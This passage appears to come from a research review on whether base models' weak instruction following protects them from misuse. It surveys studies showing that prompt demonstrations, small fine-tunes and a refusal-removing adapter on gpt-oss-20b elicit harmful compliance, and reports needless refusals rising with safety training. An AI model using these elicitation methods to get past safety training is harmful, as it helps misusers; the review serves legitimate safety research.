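The large model agreed closely with a small reasoning model throughout, which suggests that this result reflects the training and not only the difference in size. But many of the disagreements were over words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences. Those words may help a model check its work or may be mostly habit, and counting them cannot show which.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) retrained only a model's final layer. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, this was not enough for good performance on reasoning tasks, including the grade-school maths problems. They reply that retraining the final layer is an inefficient way to bring out an ability, and their own short programs did much better on the same problems. But those programs stopped improving well short of a perfect score. Grade-school maths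 is an easy test by current standards, so their reply does not rule out harder kinds of reasoning that a base model cannot do without extensive training.

### What an inability argument needs

The claim that poor instruction following protects base models from misuse is an inability argument, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes as a case that the system lacks the ability to cause harm. An inability argument is one way to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

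*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability arguments, for example by showing that a model does not reach thresholds of dangerous capability. Once models pass those thresholds, developers will have to argue instead that nobody will use the capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. That argument is hard to make for an open base model, because whoever downloads it controls both the prompt and the parameters. Poor instruction following therefore counts as a safeguard only if it shows that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities.

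A model's failure to follow plain requests is weak evidence that it lacks the ability to do what was asked. The maths scores show how much better a model can do with a little help. A convincing argument for inability would have to specify who might misuse the model, then show that it still fails when testers with similar skills and resources try hard to make it succeed. The testers would need to write demonstrations, draw many outputs and fine-tune the model. Such testing can show that a model has an ability but can't fully rule one out, because someone may later find a better method. OpenAI's tests of maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss came closer to this standard.

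## Prompting experiments on base models

Researchers can start to test whether a base model is unable to answer a request, or just unlikely to, by putting a few worked examples in its prompt. This takes far fewer resources than training. They first tried it with mostly harmless requests, to see how much of an assistant's behaviour a prompt could reproduce, and then with harmful ones.

### Which tokens post-training changes

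Lin and colleagues made their token-by-token comparison by giving an aligned model a question and letting it answer by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. Then they went through the answer one position at a time. At position $t$, they showed the base model the question and the aligned model's answer up to that point, and noted where the aligned model's next token stood in the base model's own ranking. They called this rank $\eta$ and sorted the positions into three groups:

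- unshifted, where $\eta = 1$, so both models prefer the same token
- marginal, where $1 < \eta \leq 3$, so the base model might well have chosen the token
- shifted, where $\eta > 3$, so the base model would probably have written something else

In a comparison of Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 questions, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models had similarly few shifted positions.

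The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and words that open a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the breed's name, weight and length were all unshifted. If an aligned model began its reply to the request for a bread recipe with "Great question! Here is a simple recipe", the greeting would probably be shifted, but the flour, yeast and oven temperature would not.

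At every position after the first, the base model was continuing an answer that the aligned model had begun, so these percentages measure how well a base model can carry on a good answer and give much less information about whether it would have started one. The differences between the models were largest in the first few tokens and shrank as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues also found that the base model could write a fluent answer to the dog question once it had the opening words "Thank you for asking! The". This would help a person trying to misuse a base model, because an opening is easy to supply.

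A small share of changed tokens can also make a large difference. An answer that begins "I cannot" and one that begins "Here are" differ by only a couple of tokens at first, but one refuses and the other complies. So safety training can have a large effect even though the percentage is low, and much of that effect seems to depend on a few tokens near the start of the answer.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) later compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that safety training had changed the probabilities of many ordinary words of style and structure, rather than only suppressing harmful ones. The two models come from slightly different releases, so some of the difference may not come from safety training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* found that surface-level changes to a base model were enough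 to reproduce the safety of its aligned version, though not its score on a test of truthfulness. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to models trained for reasoning and found that one form of reinforcement learning shifted far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning. The share of shifted tokens therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, so the 7.8% figure does not apply to every model.

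### A prompt that stands in for post-training

If a base model can already produce most of an answer, a prompt might supply the rest. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL. It describes how a helpful and responsible assistant behaves, then gives three questions with answers, in a total of 1,011 tokens. The prompt stays the same whatever the user asks.

Researchers tested the URIAL prompt on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful requests for safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 across the six scores when given only a simple template marking where the question ended and the answer should begin. URIAL raised this to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of Meta's chat version. With two stronger base models, the prompt did better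 than the developers' post-training. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its instruction-tuned version, and Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for its chat version.

The safety scores are the most relevant to misuse. Without demonstrations, Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 and Llama 2 70B scored 1.50, close to the bottom of the scale. With URIAL, they scored 4.29 and 4.96. One of URIAL's three example questions asks for help in hurting someone, and the answer politely declines and suggests alternatives. The base models learned this behaviour from the prompt, without safety training. But whoever runs an open model also writes the prompt, so refusals that depend on the prompt don't prevent that person from misusing the model.

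Lin and colleagues expected that developers might still need further training, not just a prompt, for coding, maths and interactive agents. The open models they tested, including the prompted base models, were weaker than OpenAI's models at coding, maths and scientific subjects. Some kinds of misuse, such as writing malicious software, depend on these skills.

### Prompted base models still fall behind

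Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL more widely and judged it less favourably. They compared nine base models, prompted with URIAL, with the official assistants built on them, using MT-Bench, a standard set of two-part conversations in which GPT-4 scores each reply out of 10. One of the nine was the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not published but let them use through a research programme.

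Averaged over both parts, the prompted base model scored lower than its assistant in all nine pairs. The gap was tiny for Llama 2 70B (7.11 against 7.20) but large for Llama 3 70B (6.40 against 8.74) and GPT-4 (6.50 against 8.99). Even on the opening question, only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B beat their assistants, and both had done very well in Lin and colleagues' tests. Lin and colleagues' strongest results therefore seem to have depended partly on their choice of models.

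Much of the gap came from the follow-up question. GPT-4's base model scored one point below the assistant on the opening question (7.96) but four points below it on the follow-up (5.04). Each of URIAL's examples contains only one question and one answer, which probably explains why the models handled a longer exchange badly. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for its assistant version.

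Scores on the opening question rose until the prompt held between 10 and 30 good examples, then levelled off. Adding examples chosen by systematic search raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81, still below the assistant's 8.27. When the team kept the three URIAL answers but attached each to the wrong question, both models they tested this on did worse than with no examples. This fits the Bayesian account of demonstrations reasonably well, since a page of mismatched answers is an unusual document for a model to continue.

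Most surprisingly, much of a base model's performance without examples depended on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. With the temperature at zero and a mild penalty on repetition, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the opening question with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the assistant. At high temperatures, the same base model did much worse, while the assistant hardly changed. Some of base models' apparent inability to follow instructions may therefore come from sampling too many unlikely tokens.

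These results are mixed evidence that poor instruction following protects base models from misuse. Post-training gives models an advantage, especially in longer conversations, and a person who knows little about a subject may need to ask follow-up questions. But a person who wants only one good answer loses much less by using a base model. Zhao and colleagues measured how well a prompted base model can assist, but they did not test harmful requests, so their scores don't show whether it would help with those.

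### Harmful requests

Wang and colleagues tested this by writing a small set of demonstrations and placing them before harmful requests. They used five base models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and two 7-billion-parameter models from China, Baichuan2 and InternLM. The requests were 240 questions, 30 in each of eight categories that OpenAI's rules prohibited: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy and economic harm.

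They compared their demonstrations with four alternatives. The first was the direct question, with labels marking the query and the place for the answer. The second was URIAL. The third used three ordinary question-and-answer pairs, with answers written by an older OpenAI model. The fourth used each developer's chat model instead of a base model. They fine-tuned the chat model on a small harmful dataset using Shadow Alignment, a method Yang and colleagues published in 2023, and then asked it the questions directly.

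Most earlier studies had counted only whether a model refused or whether its output contained something harmful. Wang and colleagues thought this too crude for base models, which rarely refuse but often give useless answers. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) later showed how counting only refusals can make another kind of weak model look safe. The study gave an instruction-tuned Qwen model 500 harmful prompts in Hausa and recorded a 100% refusal rate, but 96.2% of these refusals were of low quality, often because the model had failed to engage with the Hausa prompt at all.

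Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 give each output five scores from 1 to 5. Relevance measured how well the output did what the user asked, and off-topic outputs and refusals got a 1. Clarity measured concision and structure, factuality measured accuracy, depth measured how much evidence the output gave, and detail measured how technical it was. The researchers told GPT-4 not to mark an output down for being illegal or unethical. They used the average of the five scores as their measure of risk.

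| Base model | Direct question | URIAL | Ordinary examples | Wang and colleagues' demonstrations | Fine-tuned chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 3.61 | 3.75 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.59 | 3.42 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

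Their demonstrations gave every model its highest average, above even the averages of the fine-tuned chat models. Llama 2 7B averaged above 3.9 in all eight categories. The two smaller Llama models also averaged above 3 when the team repeated the test in Chinese, German and French, though scores were highest in English.

Wang and colleagues concluded that base models can produce output as risky as that of models fine-tuned for malicious purposes. This conclusion holds on their own measure, but its relevance to misuse depends on what that measure captures.

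### What the averages hide

The direct questions worked better than the assumption suggests. Their relevance scores ranged from 3.05 for Baichuan2 to 3.93 for Llama 2 7B, so by GPT-4's ratings the base models were already doing a good part of what the user asked, with only two labels to guide them. Depth and detail scores were lower, ranging from 1.38 to 2.21 and from 1.52 to 2.18. The typical direct answer was apparently on topic but thin and repetitive.

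For Llama 2 7B, the demonstrations raised the average by 1.25 points. Relevance rose from 3.93 to 4.44, which accounted for only about 8% of that gain. Just over half of the gain came from depth and detail, and the rest came from clarity and factuality. For Baichuan2, relevance accounted for about 17% of the gain. If poor instruction following means doing something other than what the user asked, it was a modest obstacle in these tests even without demonstrations.

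Ordinary examples already removed most of that obstacle. They produced higher relevance scores than Wang and colleagues' demonstrations for all five models, such as 4.72 against 4.22 for Llama 2 70B. The team's demonstrations mainly made the answers fuller. Fuller answers are more dangerous only if the extra material is correct and useful, which the scores can't show.

The average also mixes up things that ought to stay separate, as the scores for Llama 2 70B show.

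| Prompt for Llama 2 70B | Relevance | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 3.55 | 4.01 | 3.86 | 2.21 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| URIAL | 1.22 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 3.77 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Wang and colleagues' demonstrations | 4.22 | 4.97 | 4.85 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 4.20 |

With URIAL, the model scored 1.22 for relevance, so it almost always refused or went off topic. Refusal is more likely, because URIAL includes an example of one. Yet the model's average risk score was slightly higher with URIAL than with direct questions, because a polite refusal is clear, accurate and often well argued. A refusal that scored 5 for clarity and factuality and 1 for everything else would average 2.6, more than Baichuan2 and InternLM scored for direct questions that they partly answered.

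URIAL is a poor baseline for this experiment because its instructions included declining harmful requests. Its low relevance scores probably mean that the base models followed those instructions, not that they failed to. Relevance fell from 2.52 for the 7B model to 1.32 and 1.22 for the two larger Llama models, which suggests that the larger models followed the prompt more closely.

A mean also doesn't show how much scores vary between outputs. A model could average 3.93 for relevance by nearly always giving a fairly relevant answer, or by giving a fully relevant answer 73% of the time and a useless one otherwise. A misuser who draws several outputs would do better with the second model.

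The sampling temperature may have put the direct questions at an unfair disadvantage. Wang and colleagues report a temperature of 0.8 for the fine-tuned models but do not make clear whether they also used it for the base models. If they did, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the direct questions would have scored higher at a lower temperature, which would make the demonstrations look less essential.

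The comparison with fine-tuned chat models is also weaker than it sounds. It used only one fine-tuning method, and the two larger Llama chat models scored only 3.28 and 3.14 for relevance after that training, so they may still have refused some requests. A better fine-tuning method might have outperformed the demonstrations. The result is good evidence that a prompt can match one attack on chat models that needs few resources, but it does not show that prompting a base model is the most effective way to get harmful output.

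### Trusting the judge

GPT-4 assigned all of these scores. To check them, Wang and colleagues asked people whether they accepted GPT-4's explanations for its scores, and revised its instructions until people accepted 87.5% of the explanations. This is only partly reassuring, because these people did not score the outputs themselves, and a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong score. Lin and colleagues ran a more independent check by asking people to choose between pairs of outputs, and the people agreed with the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time. However, that check used different requests and different scoring instructions.

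Automatic judges can disagree widely about how harmful a model's outputs are. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that eight judges gave the same post-trained Llama model, Tülu 70B, harmfulness scores ranging from 0.431 to 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparisons between prompts under one judge are more reliable than the absolute scores, so the finding that demonstrations made the outputs more dangerous is more credible than any particular level of danger inferred from the 4.30 score. Even the comparisons could mislead if the judge gives higher scores to answers that look thorough.

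Factuality is the hardest score to trust. GPT-4 can grade the accuracy of an answer about fraud or malware only if it can identify the right answer, and a language model may miss the kind of confident error that another language model makes. The three Llama models' scores give some reason for doubt. With the team's demonstrations, factuality was 4.70 for the 7B model, 4.66 for the 13B model and 4.85 for the 70B model, and the smallest model had the highest overall average. Wang and colleagues infer that the risk does not vary much with size. But in Lin and colleagues' tests with URIAL, Llama 2 70B was clearly a more capable assistant than the 7B model, scoring 4.72 for helpfulness against 4.22. If a scoring method doesn't separate the two, the questions may have been too easy, or the scores may depend more on how an answer reads than on what it contains.

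### No test of actual use

Nobody in the experiment tried to use the outputs. Wang and colleagues also did not ask experts whether the answers would work or compare them with what the same person could have found through a search engine. The experiment therefore can't show that the base models added any marginal risk in NTIA's sense. Even the best detail score, 3.52 out of 5, suggests only moderate technical depth.

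The missing test matters least for hate speech, because the text itself is harmful and the scores come close to measuring that harm. It matters more for malware, which has to run to do harm, and for fraud, which has to deceive someone.

Wang and colleagues also state that the weakness "can be manipulated by almost anyone", because exploiting it requires no special knowledge or training. The experiment supports part of this. Using demonstrations takes much less hardware than fine-tuning, and a person can reuse the same ones for many requests. But the researchers wrote these demonstrations after studying what makes such prompts work, and they did not test whether inexperienced people could do the same. Someone who knows only that examples help might get results closer to those of the ordinary examples, which averaged between 3.28 and 3.75.

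Even if these criticisms are right, the assumption fails in its simple form. If a few examples had not improved the answers, the scores would have stayed close to those for direct questions, whatever the judge's faults, but they rose for every model. The two studies also agree where they overlap. Lin and colleagues' safety scores of about 1.5 for direct requests are consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that base models largely complied with such requests.

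### Newer base models

The five models date from 2023, and Wang and colleagues wrote that future research should test whether their results extend to newer and larger models. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on base models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent study, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), used safety-trained models. Demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests generally made these models more compliant, although gpt-oss-20b barely changed.

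Newer base models might give different results. Mid-training on questions with answers should make direct questions work better than they did with Llama 2, so demonstrations may add less. Zhao and colleagues' tests are consistent with this: with suitable settings, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 out of 10 on opening questions without any examples. Some newer base models also decline harmful requests without special prompting, which the five in Wang and colleagues' experiment rarely did. Nobody has measured how often these newer models would still decline after a few demonstrations of compliance.

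Newer models also know more, so their answers could do more harm. A detailed answer from Llama 2 7B was limited by what a small model could learn by 2023. Given the same prompt, a recent base model with hundreds of billions of parameters could draw on much better knowledge of chemistry or computer security. The lack of a repeat experiment on such a model is therefore a serious gap, because a developer about to publish a base model needs to know what someone could get from it.

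### Keeping base models open

Wang and colleagues ask for safeguards that leave access to base models open, rather than for developers to stop publishing them. They say a defence should block harmful demonstrations, avoid making the model's output worse, and change the base model as little as possible, so that people can still build specialised models on it.

They propose no defence that would do this, and the requirements are hard to satisfy together. Learning from examples in the prompt is one of a base model's main uses. A prompt that teaches it to sort customer complaints has the same form as one that teaches it to answer harmful questions, so a defence has to respond to the subject of the examples rather than weaken all in-context learning. A company that runs a model on its own servers could filter prompts this way, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the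 filter.

A defence for an open base model therefore has to be in the weights, but this conflicts with the demand for adaptability, because a model that companies can easily train for new purposes is also easy for a misuser to train. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning Mistral 7B on as few as three examples worked about as well as putting the same examples in its prompt. With thousands of examples, fine-tuning worked much better than prompting, particularly on follow-up questions. A defence that stopped only harmful demonstrations in the prompt would still let a misuser fine-tune the model.

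## Fine-tuning experiments on base models

A user who relies on demonstrations has to include them with every request. Someone who has downloaded the weights can instead train the model to answer, then question it like any chatbot. How well poor instruction following protects against that person depends on how much training this takes and whether a model that learns to answer requests also learns to refuse harmful ones.

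### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers, at a time when some instruction datasets held millions. They collected 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and took the other 50 from an existing set of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

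Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an older OpenAI assistant. They also tended to prefer LIMA to another LLaMA 65B that the team had tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. The researchers examined 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. When asked how to make shakshuka, a dish of eggs and tomatoes, LIMA listed ingredients and steps and gave an oven temperature.

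Increasing the number of Stack Exchange training examples up to 16-fold did not improve a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, as graded by ChatGPT. The grades did rise with better answers and more varied prompts in the training data.

Training on a few conversations also made a large difference. LIMA's 1,000 examples each contained one question and one answer, and in live conversations 15 of its 42 replies failed. After the team added 30 longer conversations to the training data, 1 reply in 46 failed. The test covered only 10 conversations. Zhao and colleagues' prompted base models fell furthest behind their assistant counterparts on follow-up questions, so this weakness may be easier to fix by training than by prompting.

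Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that writing good examples took a lot of mental effort. That effort is a weak obstacle to misuse because other people can reuse the examples, as later researchers did. A bigger gap in the study is that crowd workers did not compare LIMA with untuned LLaMA, so the results establish how good LIMA was without showing how much fine-tuning had improved it.

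### Answers without questions

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) also measured the base models before fine-tuning, and removed the questions from the training data, a method called response tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning raises $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$, the probability of an answer given its question, while response tuning raises only $p(\text{answer})$. The training data might include a bread recipe, a travel plan and an explanation of how bees make honey, but never a request for any of them. If a model learned to connect requests with answers only during instruction tuning, a response-tuned model should write good answers that don't match the requests it is given.

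The team tried this on four base models with the answers from three datasets, including LIMA. Human raters then judged the models' replies to 805 ordinary requests. The table gives the share of replies they found acceptable from the models trained on LIMA's answers.

| Base model | Untuned | Tuned on answers only | Tuned on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 87% | 93% |
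| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 92% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 83% | 86% |

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, independently ran much the same experiment with other models and another measure. A language model compared each reply with one from an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama 2 7B won 2.4% of the time before any tuning and 43.3% after training on LIMA's answers alone. OLMo 7B went from 4.7% to 43.7%. OLMo is an important check because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pre-training, whereas nobody outside Meta can rule out that Llama 2's pre-training included such data.

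A further test suggests why fine-tuning can work without the questions. Hewitt and colleagues gave each model a question and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a good answer to some other question. Untuned Llama 2 7B preferred the right answer 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version, at 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to questions, but it gave both answers less probability than text that was not an answer. Lambert gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany. Such a model may well rank "Paris" above "Berlin" while ranking another quiz question above both. Training on answers makes answers in general more likely, and the model already tends to rank the right answer above others.

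The 5% figure for untuned Llama 3.1 8B probably understates what the base model can do. Raters had to reject any reply with repeated statements or unrelated material, even if it also contained an answer. The team always took the most probable token, which makes base models prone to repetition. A person looking for one piece of information could read past that repetition. On a separate test, GPT-4 gave untuned Llama 3.1 8B an average of 2.01 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.06 after instruction tuning on LIMA. This gap is large, but less dramatic than the one between 5% and 93%.

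An and colleagues found that the questions mattered little in prompts, too. When they deleted the questions from Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt, the remaining answers worked about as well as the full prompt. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 excerpts from news articles, which GPT-4o had first rewritten in a friendly, conversational tone. The trained model's average quality score rose from 2.12 to 3.24 out of 5.

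### Poems, sums and chess games

The training data does not have to resemble the answers the user wants. Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on a single narrow task each, such as writing poems or short computer programs, and the models still wrote biographies and recipes when asked for them.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
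| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models tuned on chess games were the exception, answering almost everything with another chess game. The other models still lost most comparisons with a fully instruction-tuned model. But the team had found that reasonable answers generally win more than 10% of these comparisons, while base models' usual output wins only a few per cent.

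They then got a similar result with no training at all. They wrote three rules by hand and used them to adjust the probability that the base model gave to each possible next token $w$ after the text $x$:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x) \cdot p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)$$

The three rules raised the probability of ending the reply as it grew longer, penalised tokens that the reply had already used, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. With all three, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule reduced this to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The 15 tokens included "I", "We" and "Should", which the researchers made less likely because the base model had used them to begin mistaken refusals.

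Base models therefore seem unable to follow instructions partly because they run on, repeat themselves and start their answers badly. But the rules did not produce a good assistant. Hewitt and colleagues printed three of its answers without selecting them for quality, and judged only one, an explanation of kickball, to be really good.

A company that fine-tunes a base model only to write programs may end up with something close to a general assistant, without having planned any safety training for it. Hewitt and colleagues advise such companies to run the same safety tests as they would for a general chatbot.

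Following exact instructions takes more training than giving a sensible answer. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about how much data instruction tuning needs, and some of the disagreement may come from how they test it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used IFEval, a test whose instructions can be checked automatically, such as a required length. They built a training set of 37,000 examples for it, and it is the test on which their base models needed programs of over a megabyte. A business that feeds a model's output into other software may need this precision, but most misusers probably don't, because instructions for a crime are still useful if they run 50 words too long.

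### Refusal has to be taught

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested whether training a model only on helpful answers also makes it safe. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and gave it malicious requests. Of the first 50 replies, 44 were unsafe. The training was not meant to make the model harmful, but it taught the model to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

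The team then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples added, each a harmful request with a safe reply, usually a refusal. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100. Adding 500 to 1,000, or roughly 2 to 5% of the training data, reduced it substantially, as measured by an automatic scorer that the team had trained on human ratings. The models did not become noticeably less useful. ChatGPT rated their answers better than those of an OpenAI model 30% of the time without safety examples and 33% with 2,000. LLaMA 13B and another base model, Falcon 7B, gave similar results.

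Adding safety examples also made the model overcautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples, it gave an overcautious reply to more than half of the 50 such requests tested.

Refusal also generalized less than helpfulness did. A model can learn to write recipes from training on poems, but when the safety examples were all questions, the model complied with harmful requests phrased as commands more often than when the examples were commands.

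An and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer base models, using safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. Across four models and three datasets, average refusal rates on harmful requests were 13 to 41% after instruction tuning without added safety examples. When 100 safety examples were mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, the rates rose to 55 to 89%. Needless refusals also rose, from 4–14% to 8–24%. Models tuned without the added examples refused some harmful requests partly because some of the ordinary data already contained refusals. For example, 13 of the 1,000 examples in the LIMA dataset partly or fully decline a request. Those 13 had a modest effect on the LIMA model, which responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts and did worse when the bad intention was implicit.

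Base models can sometimes learn when to refuse without being shown which requests to refuse. In one experiment, An and colleagues trained models on 500 refusals, without the requests that prompted them, mixed with answers from LIMA. Llama 3.1 8B then refused an average of 85% of harmful requests, up from 38%, and 29% of harmless requests that looked similar. The same training raised Mistral 7B's refusals of harmful requests only from 24 to 41%. The base models could evidently distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, but most of the models refused reliably only after training that included the requests.

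These studies do not compare one base model's replies to harmful requests before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so they can't show how much the tuning adds to the danger. Taken together, though, they suggest that poor instruction following is unreliable protection. Someone can train a base model to follow instructions using recipes, poems and travel advice, and a filter for harmful training data would find nothing to block. Refusal depends on someone adding examples of it to the training data, which a misuser will not do. Further fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals of a model that has already had safety training.

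Developers also leave out safety training for innocent reasons. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) presents an open multilingual base model and two instruction-tuned versions. The developers released the tuned versions because people find it hard to judge a base model by talking to it, and they expected fuller fine-tuning and alignment to follow. Someone who downloads such a version gets a model that answers questions without having to train it.

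### Turning an assistant back into a base model

In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b without its base model, the researcher Jack Morris published a version that behaved much like a base model. According to VentureBeat (2025), he first tried prompting the model to behave this way, which did not work. He then trained an adapter, a set of about 60 million added parameters (0.3% of the model's total) that adjusts the model's output. The result, gpt-oss-20b-base, continues ordinary text and no longer reasons step by step before answering.

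Morris said that he had not recovered the weights of OpenAI's original base model, but had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error". His model should therefore give roughly the same probabilities to the same continuations, even if its parameters are different. Outsiders cannot measure the error because OpenAI has never published the original. The model also retains some assistant behavior. It sometimes replies as a polite chatbot if a prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant, and it can still reason in OpenAI's own chat format, though less well.

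The case somewhat supports the view that post-training adds a thin layer to what a model learned before. Morris's adapter weakened both the model's habit of following instructions and its refusals. If poor instruction following were strong protection, it should have made up for at least some of the lost refusals. But VentureBeat reported that the new model would give instructions that the original refuses to give, including for building weapons and planning illegal activities. This is weak evidence, since VentureBeat gave no success rates and did not report whether the instructions would work. The new model also kept some of its post-training, so it may follow requests better than OpenAI's real base model would.

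### Skill and hardware

A defender of the safeguard can answer that most people have never trained a language model and do not own the equipment. But the amount of computing is small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. LIMA had 65 billion parameters and made at most 15 passes over 750,000 tokens:

$$6 \times (65 \times 10^{9}) \times (7.5 \times 10^{5}) \times 15 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

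This is about 0.05 petaflop/s-days, or roughly a hundredth of what OpenAI spent on the supervised step for InstructGPT.

Memory is a more serious constraint, because the model has to fit on the hardware. Bianchi and colleagues trained each of their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on two workstation graphics cards. An and colleagues compressed their models to save memory and used cards with 48 or 80 gigabytes. People can rent such cards by the hour. Neither group gave a price, but the Llama 2 experiment that NTIA cited cost less than $200, which suggests roughly how much such training costs.

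The cost of fine-tuning rises steeply with model size. The base models in these experiments had between 2 and 65 billion parameters. Tuning one with several hundred billion would require a cluster of expensive processors, even for 1,000 examples. Hardware is therefore a real barrier to an individual who wants to tune the largest and most knowledgeable open base models, as Tse and colleagues argued.

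Fine-tuning a base model takes less skill than it seems to, because researchers publish their code and datasets and a beginner can follow them. Once one capable person has tuned a model and uploaded it, others can use it without knowing how to fine-tune. Bianchi and colleagues warned in 2023 that many instruction-tuned models without proper safety training were already available on free platforms.

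### What a thousand examples cannot teach

None of these experiments made a model more knowledgeable. An and colleagues gave their models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, before and after tuning. All 24 tuned models scored lower than their base models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 63.4% to 59.8% after instruction tuning on Alpaca, although people found far more of its replies acceptable.

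*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) separates an ability from its expression more directly. It compares how well OLMo 2 base models and their instruction-tuned versions keep track of things in a story. On an explicit test, which required the models to answer questions, instruction tuning raised scores by up to 52.4 percentage points. On an implicit test of the same ability, scores did not improve, and that of the smallest model mentioned, with 1 billion parameters, fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Instruction tuning helped the models answer questions about the story but did not make them better at following it.

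A model that never learned a dangerous subject may therefore answer confidently after the same tuning but give a misuser nothing useful. The ratings in these studies would not show this, because the requests were mostly everyday ones and the judges of harmful replies checked for compliance or toxicity, not whether a plan would work.

Adding expertise to a base model requires different data than teaching it to follow instructions, and it is much less certain to work. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss-120b stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold, and a misuser whose base model lacks the relevant knowledge would have fewer specialists and less computing power than OpenAI. If the model already has the knowledge, fine-tuning it on 1,000 recipes and travel plans may be enough for its answers to include that knowledge.

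## Instruction following and refusal in released base models

The common description of base models as neither following instructions nor refusing harmful ones fits GPT-3 better than many of the base models published since 2024. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of how chat models refuse, states the second part of this description, that "base models do not refuse harmful requests". But the developer may already have put millions of instruction-following examples into the pre-training data, so someone who downloads a base model may not need to fine-tune it on a thousand more, such as requests for recipes and travel plans.

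### Instruction data before post-training

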